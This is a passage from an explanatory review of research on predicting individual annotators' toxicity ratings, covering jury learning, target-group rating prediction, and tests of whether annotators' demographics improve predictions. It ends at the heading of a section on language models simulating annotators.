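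The rebuild by Xu and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct replication, and it did poorly on the Kumar data even after extra tuning. It had five cross layers instead of three and trained for at most ten passes through the data, while the team's own model was allowed fifty. Annotators missing from the training data all received the same list of random numbers, which could easily mislead a network that relies on annotator embeddings. The low overlap between training and test annotators is also puzzling, because after an ordinary random split by comment, almost everyone who rated twenty comments would still have some in the training data. The result suggests that jury learning may not transfer easily to another team's setup, but it doesn't refute the original score.

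### Sixteen juries for an imaginary platform

Gordon and colleagues surveyed 18 moderators online to learn what people would do with the power to choose a jury, which accuracy doesn't measure. The survey took 30 to 45 minutes and paid $40. Seventeen of the participants moderated on the chat service Discord, five on Reddit and two on the streaming site Twitch, with some active on more than one. All were between 18 and 34. Twelve were White, and four were non-binary.

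The survey described a fictional social network called YourPlatform that was choosing between an ordinary classifier and a jury algorithm. Each moderator saw one of five sets of sample comments, then filled the twelve seats on a jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The team left two juries out of the analysis because the moderators who chose them had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

The team compared the remaining 16 with the implicit jury, the mix of annotators whose ratings decide an ordinary classifier's labels. They calculated this mix by averaging each group's share of a comment's annotators over all comments in the dataset. The implicit jury was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors, or about nine seats in twelve, and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors, or nearly four seats. The second multiple is so large because only about 1%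 of the annotators are non-binary.

Men, women and political independents lost seats. The shares of liberals and conservatives didn't change significantly.

The team also reports that, on average, 10.3 of the twelve jurors had at least one "non-majority" attribute. This figure is less striking than it sounds because it counts political independents as non-majority, although the original dataset had oversampled them.

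In their written answers, 13 moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they had prioritized groups targeted in the sample comments. To explain why they gave some groups more of a voice, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge and six mentioned historical harm or marginalization. Three considered how likely a group was to find the content toxic, which is close to choosing jurors for their expected verdict.

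The form may have pushed the moderators towards diversity. It listed seven options for race, so spreading the seats evenly over them would produce a jury that was 86% non-White. An even split between women, men and non-binary people would give non-binary jurors four seats, almost exactly the average the moderators chose. The juries might have been quite different if the form had shown each group's share of the platform's users or offered different categories. The finding that moderators reject the implicit jury when asked is fairly convincing, but the exact multiples depend on the options the form listed.

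The team also asked in the survey how legitimate each algorithm seemed, meaning how willing people would be to defer to its decisions, and repeated the study with ordinary platform users. Both sets of results are in the supplementary material, and the article's main claims don't depend on them.

### One decision in seven

After the survey, the team ran the moderators' juries through the model. They had to drop an average of 4% of the requested jurors, those with the rarest combinations of attributes, because the dataset didn't contain enough people who matched.

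For the people who filled the remaining seats, the ordinary classifier had an MAE of 1.05, compared with 0.90 for annotators in general. Jury learning's error was 0.62, almost the same as before. This is probably the study's best argument for the method, because the classifier was least accurate about the people moderators wanted to hear from. According to its description, the test used all the comments these jurors had rated, but it is unclear whether the training comments were left out. If they were included, the error on new comments could be higher.

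The juries' verdicts differed from the classifier's on 13.6% of comments on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators. In *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Gordon called this "a lot of different decisions" and said that the ones on edge cases could make a big difference to a forum. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits of comments from large Reddit communities, in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments. Switching from the classifier to a chosen jury thus changed about as many decisions as switching from one human moderator to another might.

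Gordon and colleagues attribute the changed decisions to the juries' greater diversity, but their comparison replaced both the implicit jury with the moderators' juries and the ordinary classifier with the jury learning model. Two models with different errors would disagree about some borderline comments even if they represented the same people. The team could have separated the two effects by running jury learning with the implicit jury's composition, then counting how many decisions changed when they switched to the moderators' juries. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 13.6% comes from the moderators' choices.

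Comments whose verdict changed were more divisive than the others. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments, a statistically significant difference. If disagreement means that one annotator chose "toxic" and the other "not toxic", these rates correspond to opinion splits of roughly 63–37 and 75–25. The result fits the idea that juries matter most where people disagree, but almost any change to a classifier would produce the same pattern, because divisive comments tend to have average ratings near the threshold, where a small shift is enough to change the verdict.

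These results don't show that the new decisions were better, because nobody asked the people targeted by the comments, or members of a real community, which verdict they preferred. The survey, which the team describes as a field evaluation, used a fictional platform and a simplified form. Moderators didn't see the verdicts their juries would give, so they couldn't change the jury if they disliked its decision, which is how the full interface is supposed to work.

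### Panels of real moderators

As of October 2026, no platform appears to have reported using jury learning to moderate live content, and no other team appears to have published a repeat of the moderator survey. The closest follow-up is Venire, a tool Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit moderators. Like jury learning, it predicts how each person would judge a new case, but it uses the predictions only to identify cases on which the moderation team is likely to disagree. It recommends a panel for those cases, and human moderators vote.

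Venire avoids the main risk in jury learning, which is that the model attributes to a juror a view they don't hold. A bad prediction wastes some time or lets a disputed case go to a single moderator, as it would have without Venire. Panels do take more labour. In a simulation on a large public toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. The share needed was 60% on a smaller dataset, where crowdworkers applied a real rule from the Reddit debating community r/ChangeMyView. The model identified controversial cases on that dataset about as well as a human rater.

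Koshy and colleagues then watched moderators from other communities use the tool on real cases from r/ChangeMyView while thinking aloud. The moderators found the recommendations useful for deciding when to call a panel, and the panels made them more confident about difficult cases. However, this was a study session, not a deployment, and the participants were enforcing another community's rule.

Venire lets any moderator on the team vote, so there is no jury composition to choose. In the stricter of the two designs that the researchers first showed to moderators, the majority decides. A moderator from the group a comment attacks is therefore more likely to be heard than if a colleague handled the case alone, but the other moderators can still outvote them.

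## Predicting the ratings of the group a text targets

Jury learning represents the group a comment targets only if a practitioner reserves seats for it, either on every jury or through a conditional jury. Fleisig and colleagues built a system that automatically predicts which group a comment targets and then how annotators from that group would rate it. They did not leave the selection to a person because whoever picks the jury may not recognize whom a comment is about, and may favour jurors who are likely to agree with them.

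### One comment through both modules

The module that predicts the target group is GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. It was trained further on Social Bias Frames, a dataset that pairs posts with the groups they demean. Given a comment, it generates a list of groups. For the invented comment "Women are too emotional to be surgeons," the list might contain only "women". The output is free text because posts target too many different groups for a fixed set of options. The program then replaces variants of a group's name with a standard one, so that "Latinx folks" becomes "Hispanic", and searches written descriptions of the annotators for the listed groups.

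The rating module is RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, which the team trained on Jigsaw's toxicity data and then on the Kumar ratings. For each annotator, it takes a few sentences about the person, followed by the comment, and outputs one predicted rating from 0 to 4. One example in the paper describes a white woman aged 55 to 64 who has a bachelor's degree, is a parent and a political independent, and thinks religion is very important. Other sentences give survey answers, such as which kinds of websites someone uses, whether toxic comments have ever targeted them, and whether they think such comments are a problem. The team wrote these facts as sentences so that RoBERTa could use what it had learned about different groups from ordinary text.

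The system averages these predictions over the target group:

$$\hat r_{\text{target}}(x) = \frac{1}{|M(x)|}\sum_{j \in M(x)} \hat r(x, a_j)$$

where $M(x)$ is the set of annotators who belong to any group on the list for comment $x$, and $a_j$ is the description of annotator $j$.

Suppose two women and three men rated the comment about surgeons, and the module predicts 3.1 and 1.7 for the women and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the men. The median of the five is 0.6, so the usual procedure would label the comment harmless, but the women's average is 2.4. Given the gap between the median and the women's average, a platform could send the comment to a human moderator, or a developer could treat the comment's majority label as a probable mistake.

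### Prediction errors

The team tested the system on 5,000 comments from the Kumar dataset. The baseline was a version that received only the comment and predicted the same rating for everyone. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| What the model predicted | Comment only | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average rating of everyone who rated the comment | 0.49 | 0.41 |
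| A target-group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating of the target-group members | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance among the target-group members | 1.69 | 1.22 |

Predictions were slightly less accurate for target-group members than for annotators in general. Fleisig and colleagues had expected this because the members tend to come from groups with few annotators for the model to learn from. The error was also larger for the members' average rating than for the whole panel's. Each comment has only five raters, often including just one or two members of the target group, so averaging cancels out little of the error in their predicted ratings.

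The system matters most when members object, so the team also calculated the error only for comments that members rated at least 1 on average. That error fell from 0.96 to 0.80. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so a model that predicted high ratings for everything could do well on it. The system's main purpose is to identify comments on which the target group and the majority disagree, but the team doesn't report how often it did so correctly.

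Accuracy also varied with annotators' politics. The error was 0.37 for conservatives and 1.24 for liberals, and the figure for liberals was well above the average error of the model given only the comment. The paper doesn't explain why the two groups differed.

### When the system consults the wrong people

The Kumar dataset doesn't record whom each comment targets, so Fleisig and colleagues labelled 100 test comments by hand. The target-group module named exactly the right groups for 58% of them and at least one right group for 81%. With so few comments, the 58% figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

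A wrong list gives the wrong verdict even if every annotator's predicted rating is correct. If the list omits the group that a racist comment attacks, that group's members don't enter the average, and the system has no evidence against the majority's label. Race accounted for 33% of the missed groups, more than any other category, and religion for another 23%. Even a correct list sometimes doesn't help, because the annotator descriptions include how important religion is to a person but not which religion they follow. A search for Muslim annotators would find nobody.

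The errors in the table leave all this out. The team measured how well the system predicted the ratings of people in the *predicted* target group. If the module mistook a comment about Black people for one about women, and the system then predicted women's ratings accurately, this would count as a success.

Comments about people who belong to two groups cause another problem, because the system pools everyone who belongs to either group. For an insult aimed at Black women, the module might list "Black people" and "women". If Black annotators were 16% of the pool and women half of it, only about one in seven people consulted would be a Black woman.

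### Why annotator IDs helped one system and not the other

Identifying the annotator cut jury learning's error from 0.81 to 0.61 on this dataset. But when Fleisig and colleagues added annotator IDs to a system that used the comment and the same demographic attributes, its error rose from 0.77 to 0.80.

The data had no annotator IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues gave an ID to each distinct set of survey and demographic answers. Some annotators might therefore have been mixed up, but this can't explain much of the difference, because fewer than 9% of the sets matched more than one annotator.

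The team suspects the cause is how the model processes an ID. RoBERTa was trained on ordinary text, where an arbitrary code in front of a comment has no meaning, whereas jury learning trains an embedding for each annotator. Other evidence fits this explanation. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) compared methods on seven datasets and found that a learned embedding for each annotator worked best where annotators agreed least. Jaggi and colleagues, who matched the error of 0.61, put each person's earlier ratings into the written description, in a form a language model can use.

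The descriptions may also have served as IDs for individual annotators. More than nine in ten fitted only one annotator, and most of that person's other ratings were probably in the training data. This could explain why either demographics or survey answers alone gave an error of 0.79, while the two together gave 0.69. If so, the system still tracks individuals, which creates a risk of re-identification. Testing it on annotators absent from the training data would show how much of the improvement depends on recognizing particular people.

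### Asking annotators for less

Questions about sexual orientation or gender identity can put annotators off, and in some places answering honestly is dangerous. Fleisig and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of questions whose answers would still predict ratings well.

They first trained models that were given one fact about each annotator. None was a real improvement on the model given no facts, which had an error of 0.88. The lowest errors came from using the person's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem (0.87) and race (0.88). Several other facts, including gender and political leaning, raised the error to 1.0. A model should be able to ignore a useless fact, so these results suggest that training was unstable.

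The team then built up a set of facts step by step. A model with just three (race, the opinion on toxic posts, and the kinds of social media a person uses) had an error of 0.79, the same as the model with full demographics but well above the 0.69 of the model with all the demographics and survey answers. *Are we chasing ghosts?* gives some independent support for the choice of facts, linking polarized toxicity ratings to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examines, and also to their opinions on toxicity. The opinion question probably works because it comes close to asking people how strict they are.

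The system needs less personal information to predict an annotator's rating than to choose whose rating to predict. Adding LGBT status by itself did not improve accuracy, but without it the system can't identify the LGBTQ+ annotators whose ratings it should predict for a homophobic comment. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that indirect questions could help. For example, a person's social media use may indicate their age without revealing it. They also warn that such substitutes may distort the data.

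### Are the targets the best judges of harm?

Fleisig and colleagues give a moral reason and a factual one for consulting the target group. Its members have the strongest claim to judge a harm because it affects them, and they probably have the most relevant experience of it. Studies that compare insiders with outsiders provide some evidence about the second claim.

Some of these studies suggest that outsiders overlook harm. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, had three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people label 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. According to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes a study in which outsiders were less likely than the people who wrote the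 posts to notice implicit references to bullying. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), a larger study, finds only a mild tendency for annotators to rate hate against their own group more severely than outsiders do, and not in every group.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, more often found the reverse. They recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 short texts about eight groups. Three members of the target group and three outsiders rated each text. Outsiders rated texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, and texts about Asian people as less toxic.

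Either pattern is consistent with members knowing more, but neither proves it, because these studies have no independent measure of harm. The comparison is also somewhat indirect. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a text would be toxic to the target group, so members were also judging on behalf of others. In DIVE, judging on behalf of others narrowed the gaps between groups.

The argument also needs a limit on which groups count as targets. Fleisig and colleagues' module predicted groups including "racist" and "educated". Taken literally, the rule would let racists decide whether a comment condemning racists is harmful. Someone has to exclude such cases, so automatic selection doesn't entirely remove the practitioner's choice.

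### Comments that set two groups against each other

Fleisig and colleagues expect their approach to have trouble with texts that pit groups against each other, such as those stating that members of one group hurt another. If a comment claims that transgender women are a danger to other women, the module might list both groups, and the system would then pool their members. Suppose the pool has fifty cisgender women for every transgender woman, and the cisgender women would rate the comment 0.8 on average and the transgender women 3.5. The pooled average would be about 0.85, so the majority within the target group would outweigh the transgender women, as the majority of all annotators might have.

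Averaging each group's ratings separately would reveal the conflict, but the platform would still need a way to settle it. It could side with whichever group objects more. This would protect the transgender women here, but the same rule could let members of a religious community suppress a woman's account of the abuse she suffered in it. Both sides have relevant experience in such cases, so the platform can't use the argument from experience to decide whose judgment should prevail.

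The team reports that the model's error changed by no more than 0.02 for texts with up to four target groups. This shows that the model predicts the pooled annotators' ratings about as well as before, but it doesn't show that pooling them is right.

Texts that involve several groups can also be hard for annotators to judge. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Of these, 25 contained more than one of the study's three slurs. One annotator was uncomfortable judging posts that also referred to groups other than their own.

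### Groups without a shared view

The same study's main finding is that members of a group often disagree about slurs against their own group. Chance and colleagues asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing a slur against their own community. When asked whether a moderation system should report a post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, the annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.17 to 0.20 for each slur. They disagreed partly because of personal history and missing context. For example, two annotators disagreed about a post because only one of them read it as a reference to Beyoncé.

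The sample is small, and the annotators came from networks for AI researchers, so these figures may not hold for the wider communities. Still, people with similar education and professional knowledge might agree more than a random sample would. Chance and colleagues conclude that group membership alone doesn't make an annotator's label a reliable standard.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from three larger datasets. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and pairs from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. The ratings a system gets from the target group therefore depend heavily on which members it consults.

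Fleisig and colleagues predict the variance among members' ratings as well as the average, so that a platform can see when the group is divided. Using demographics and survey answers reduced the error in the predicted variance by 28%, to 1.22, which is still large. If variance means the average squared distance from the mean, it is 0 when two members agree and 1 when they rate a comment 1 and 3, so the typical error is bigger than the difference between these cases.

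Disagreements may also be worth discussing among the annotators. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a hate speech project that used consultation to find out why its annotators disagreed and to help them understand one another's interpretations. Fleisig and colleagues likewise recommend using their model to help collect more judgments from a community, not to replace asking its members.

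### Making the target group's labels the standard

The idea of separately modeling the judgments of the people a text targets predates this system. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, divided annotators into groups and trained a classifier on each group's labels. Combining the classifiers significantly increased the share of hate speech detected.

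Suvarna and colleagues go further and propose using the target group's labels as the gold standard for toxicity. Panels of three group members and panels of three outsiders reached different labels on 27.5% of their texts. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because the panels are small. If 30% of each group would call a text toxic, the majority votes of the two panels would still differ about 34% of the time.

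The team trained the same language model on three versions of the labels and tested each resulting model against the target group's labels on 669 texts. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on the target group's labels, 74.9% with everyone's labels combined, and 72.3% with outsiders' labels. The first model got only two more texts right than the second, even though testing against the target group's labels favoured it. Accuracy was 64.3% before any of this training, so using people's ratings made much more difference than choosing whose to use. However, the groups did not dispute most of the texts, so overall accuracy may not reflect how the models did on the disputed ones.

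This kind of standard depends on members of the targeted group who are willing to read attacks on it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* recommends recruiting them but warns of the psychological harm of repeated exposure to slurs and threats. It calls for at least fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to the evaluation of AI systems. It cites a study in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did, and warns that a single benchmark label can hide whose values it reflects. It recommends that developers get feedback from affected communities when choosing test scenarios and defining risks. It supports its case with examples but does not test whether benchmarks built this way better predict real harm.

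*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a formula for weighing affected communities against six other groups, including regulators, technical experts and industry. Each group $k$ gets a score $u_k$ that depends partly on its expertise and on impact, and its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{7} e^{u_i}}$$

If all seven scores are equal, affected communities get one seventh of the total weight, or 14%. Raising their score by 1 increases their share to 31%, so the result depends heavily on who sets the scores. The other six groups could still outvote them at 31%.

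## Does knowing an annotator's demographics help?

Jury learning and the system built by Fleisig and colleagues use annotators' demographic attributes both to select whose ratings count and to help predict those ratings. The attributes improve the predictions only if people in a group rate texts alike in ways the model can't learn from each person's past ratings.

Assuming that a group's average view is also the view of any one member is the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson analysed in 1950. Orlikowski and colleagues illustrate it with the finding that white annotators are, on average, more likely to label African American English as toxic, which doesn't mean that any particular white annotator will. A group average can still be a reasonable first guess about an annotator when nothing else is known about them.

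### Real groups and shuffled groups

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership improves predictions about individual annotators. They used part of the Kumar dataset, in which 5,002 annotators gave 111,780 ratings to 22,360 comments, and counted a rating of 2 or more as toxic. They started from the multi-task network of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, which has a separate output head for each annotator. They inserted a layer for each demographic group between the shared language model and the heads. In the gender version, predictions for a woman passed through the layer for women and then through her own head. Other versions grouped people by age, education or sexual orientation.

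Each group layer adds 590,592 parameters, and a larger network may do better however annotators are grouped. The team therefore trained a third network with the same layers but assigned annotators to groups at random, keeping the relative group sizes. This shuffled network has the same capacity as the one with real groups, so only similarities among annotators in the same group could give the real groups an advantage.

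The table gives the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "toxic" and "not toxic", as a percentage for some of the groups. About 70% of the ratings in this sample had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have a macro F1 of only 41%.

| Annotators | Number | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,450 | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
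| Men | 2,116 | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Non-binary | 23 | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 489 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.34 | 64.70 | 62.77 |
| Did not finish high school | 25 | 58.28 | 62.12 | 60.17 |

None of the differences between the networks was statistically significant. The youngest annotators show why the control matters. Adding real age groups raised their score by about one point, which would look like a benefit of knowing their age if shuffled groups hadn't raised it just as much. (Men's higher scores don't mean that men are easier to predict, because the groups mostly rated different comments.)

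The result is much weaker for small groups. Only 23 annotators were non-binary, so each test round had about 115 of their ratings. Scores varied by six or seven points between rounds, so a real gain of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. Even for women, scores varied by about one point, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

The design also limited what the group layers could contribute. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents a comment, a group layer computes $G_g h + b_g$, and annotator $j$'s head then computes

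$$W_j(G_g h + b_g) + c_j = (W_j G_g)\,h + (W_j b_g + c_j)$$

The result is still a linear function of $h$, which the head could have represented without the group layer. The layer can therefore help only during training, by using each member's ratings to improve predictions for others in the group. This should have helped here if members rated alike, since each head had about 17 training ratings to set 1,538 values.

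Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that groups based on one attribute may be too coarse, since being a man can mean something different depending on education. They also expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups, but the Kumar comments cover toxicity in general.

### Why jury learning's result is compatible

The jury learning results are compatible with this finding, even though that model used group embeddings on the same dataset and greatly reduced the prediction error. Gordon and colleagues added each annotator's identity to a model that already had group information. Only Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group information improves a model that already includes the annotator's identity.

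Group information alone did improve on the ordinary classifier, but that classifier was trained on merged labels, so some of the gain may have come from training on individual ratings.

How much a group average should count depends on how many ratings we have from the person. A standard statistical estimate of an annotator's strictness combines the two:

$$\hat\theta_j = w\,\bar y_j + (1-w)\,\mu_g, \qquad w = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

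Here $\bar y_j$ is the average of the person's $n$ ratings, adjusted for how toxic the comments were, and $\mu_g$ is the group's average. $\tau$ is the spread of strictness among the group's members, and $\sigma$ is the spread of one person's ratings around their own level.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 4. For a new annotator with no ratings, $w$ is 0 and the estimate is just the group average. After one rating, the person's own record gets 34% of the weight, and after twenty it gets 91%. Most annotators in the Kumar dataset have about twenty ratings, so knowing their group should add little to the model's estimate of their general strictness. It could still help on a particular subject. Someone who has rated twenty comments may have seen only one about gay people, and for the next such comment the group's average would still get most of the weight.

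### Known and new annotators in five datasets

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested all the combinations that earlier studies had left out. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict individual ratings on five tasks. The model received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the annotator's ID number, or both. The data contained 21,632 texts and about 148,000 ratings.

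The team tested each version twice. In one test, the texts were new but the annotators had other ratings in the training data. In the other, the annotators were new. The last column of the table shows how many people shared the most common combination of the four attributes.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | New annotators in the test | People with the most common profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 53 | 16 |
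| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 53 | 17 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 102 | 24 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 123 | 25 | 6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 297 | 86 |

For known annotators, adding attributes improved macro F1 on all five tasks, but adding the ID number improved it much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID alone. A smaller experiment with another language model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern on the two tasks tested.

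For new annotators, neither attributes nor IDs gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. An ID can't help with someone the model has never seen, but attributes should have helped if the model had learned how groups rate. This leaves the question of why attributes helped with known annotators.

The team thinks this is because a profile often works as an ID. Only one person in the offensiveness data was a non-binary white annotator aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, so the model could associate that description with the person's other ratings. To check this, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators with unique profiles to those with the most common ones. Attributes helped most with the unique profiles and gave no consistent gain for the common ones. This supports the suspicion that the written descriptions in Fleisig and colleagues' system also served partly as IDs.

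Another possible explanation is that people with rare profiles have had unusual experiences that shape their ratings. The test on new annotators can't settle this, because a profile that only one person has cannot appear in both the training and test data. But since a meaningless ID number worked better than the attributes, the simpler explanation is that the attributes help by identifying individual annotators.

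The safety data may overstate how much IDs help. Its 123 raters apparently include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work, and a rater who gives every conversation the same label is very easy to predict from an ID.

The null result for new annotators also has limits. The safety test had only 25 of these annotators, and repeating the training 30 times didn't make up for so few people. The profiles left out politics and sexual orientation, and the texts weren't selected for attacking particular groups. The study is good evidence against assuming that four basic attributes will let a model predict a new annotator's ratings, but it doesn't rule out that some attributes could.

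Annotator IDs also helped the model predict the distribution of ratings, especially for texts on which people disagreed. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement therefore has reason to record which annotator gave each rating, even if the system reports only the overall distribution.

### Richer profiles

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, arguing that combinations of attributes help even where single attributes do not. They used part of the Kumar dataset with eight attributes per person, including politics, income and the importance of religion. Their model learns a representation of each profile and moves the profiles of people who agree on a text closer together. Its F1 score for predicting individual toxicity ratings was 0.645, compared with 0.543 for the multi-task network. On a hate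 speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

They attribute the 2023 null result to the separate heads, which had too few ratings to learn from. The criticism is fair for the heads, but the layer for women was trained on ratings from 2,450 people and still didn't help.

The higher scores are also less impressive than they look. About 45% of the ratings in the toxicity test were "toxic", so a program that always answered "toxic" would have an F1 of about 0.62, which is higher than the multi-task network's score and close to the new model's.

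A more serious problem is that the model may be recognizing individual annotators. The published counts imply that about two thirds of the annotators in the toxicity test, and all but one in the hate speech test, also had ratings in the training data. Their profiles have seven or eight attributes, so many probably match only one person. The study doesn't compare its model with an annotator embedding or with shuffled profiles, so it can't separate the effect of group patterns from the effect of recognizing individuals.

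A simple check would be to shuffle the profiles so that every annotator gets someone else's complete profile. A unique profile would still identify one person but would no longer describe them. If the shuffled profiles worked as well as the real ones, the gain must have come from identifying individual annotators.

### When attributes help with strangers

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) provide better evidence that attributes can be useful, because they tested new annotators and included shuffled demographics. They split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators) into training and test data in 1,400 different ways, and measured how much attributes improved a simple classifier's ROC AUC on each split.

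Attributes helped most when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments, probably because consistent training labels make a group's pattern easier to learn and disputed test comments leave more disagreement for that pattern to explain. In one favourable case, real attributes raised the AUC from 64.73 to 66.01 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while shuffled ones lowered it to 64.54. In three less favourable combinations of data and model, the change was between −0.01 and +0.18.

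When the researchers removed the middle label, "unclear", typical disagreement fell to 7.7% of its original level, and the link between disagreement in the test data and the benefit of attributes disappeared. Much of the benefit of demographics may therefore have come from predicting who would find a comment borderline. A moderation dataset that allows only "toxic" or "not toxic" would lose that information.

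Cai and Zafarani used these findings to design a classifier that relies on demographics only when the text leaves it uncertain:

$$z = z_{\text{text}} + \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right)$$

The scores $z_{\text{text}}$ come from the text alone, and $r$ is a correction based on the text and the annotator's attributes. When the uncertainty $u$ of the text-only prediction is well below the threshold $\tau$, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and the attributes have almost no effect. The value $T$ controls how gradually their effect grows as $u$ rises.

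With BERTweet as the language model, this design raised the AUC for new annotators from 87.07 to 87.39, about twice the gain from simply adding attributes to the input. The gain was larger on POPQUORN, from 71.55 to 75.71. POPQUORN is a much smaller collection and the source of the offensiveness task in *Beyond Demographics*.

### One person's rating or a group's average

A demographic difference too small to help predict one person's ratings can still matter for an average. Wang and colleagues found that no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text in any of their three datasets. In DICES, the maximum was 1.7%. Even at 6.2%, knowing the attribute would reduce the root mean square error in predicting one person's rating by only about 3%.

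The rest of a person's difference from others partly cancels out when we average over many people. If the real share of a group that objects to a text is $p$ and the model predicts $\hat p$, the expected squared error for the average of $n$ members is

$$E\big[(\hat p - \bar y)^2\big] = (\hat p - p)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the $n$ members who object, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between members. Suppose 40% of a group would call a text offensive, compared with 35% of all annotators. Predicting 40% instead of 35% reduces the expected squared error by 1% for one member, 11% for the average of twelve and 51% for the average of a hundred. The group information is the same each time, but averaging over more members leaves less individual variation in the error.

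Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in language models they trained. Adding annotators' attributes barely changed the F1 score for individuals, which was 0.355 with them and 0.357 without. The squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.179 for group averages and from 0.120 to 0.095 for the average of all annotators.

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with what the groups think. The model without attributes received only the text, so it had no basis for predicting different answers for different annotators. If 30% of people find a text offensive and the model predicts "no" for everyone, the squared error in the predicted share is 0.09. Predicting "yes" for a random 20% would cut this to 0.01 without using any information about the annotators. The main comparison doesn't include a test with shuffled profiles to rule this out.

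Other results from the study suggest the models did learn something real. Models that had to reason explicitly about how an annotator's background might matter were better at identifying which groups rate more strictly overall. They were much worse at identifying the texts on which a group departs from its usual pattern. The best result on that test was less than four percentage points above chance, and only models without the extra training did significantly better than chance.

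*P1SCO* (2026) likewise reports that gender, age, politics, nationality and personality significantly predict how people label social interactions on Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, and that annotators in demographically similar groups agree more with each other. These results are compatible with the failures to predict individuals, since a statistically significant tendency can still be weak.

### What a demographic seat is for

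Every juror in jury learning has past ratings in the dataset. If a practitioner reserves a seat for a woman, gender determines which annotators are eligible, but the model can predict the chosen juror's rating mainly from her own past ratings. The weak link between demographic attributes and individual ratings is therefore not a reason to avoid reserving the seat.

Deciding who should be represented is a separate question from finding what predicts a rating. The kinds of social media a person uses were among the three most useful facts in Fleisig and colleagues' model, but using a particular website gives no one a special claim to judge a racist comment. Adding a group layer for non-binary annotators did not measurably improve accuracy, but the moderators in Gordon and colleagues' survey still gave non-binary people nearly a third of the jury seats. Their reasons were mostly about fairness,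 which a better prediction score wouldn't have addressed.

A reserved seat doesn't guarantee a particular opinion, though. If women rate a comment 0.2 higher on average than the jurors they replace, giving them six of the twelve seats raises the jury's average by only 0.1. If the gap is a full point, the same six seats raise it by 0.5. A practitioner should therefore compare verdicts on the comments that matter to the group, since an average over all comments could hide most of the effect.

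Reserving seats for a group also requires real annotators from that group. If a dataset has no Muslim annotators, a developer could still enter "Muslim" into a model and get a predicted rating, but the results for new annotators suggest that this rating would often be little better than a guess from the text alone. The developer would need to recruit Muslim annotators and collect enough ratings from each to learn how they judge.

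## Language models asked to stand in for annotators

If a large language model could accurately simulate any juror a practitioner described, a platform could fill missing seats on a jury without recruiting anyone. Researchers have tried two ways to do this. Persona prompting gives the model a description of a person, usually demographic. Few-example prompting gives it some of a real annotator's ratings to imitate.

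### What the prompts contain

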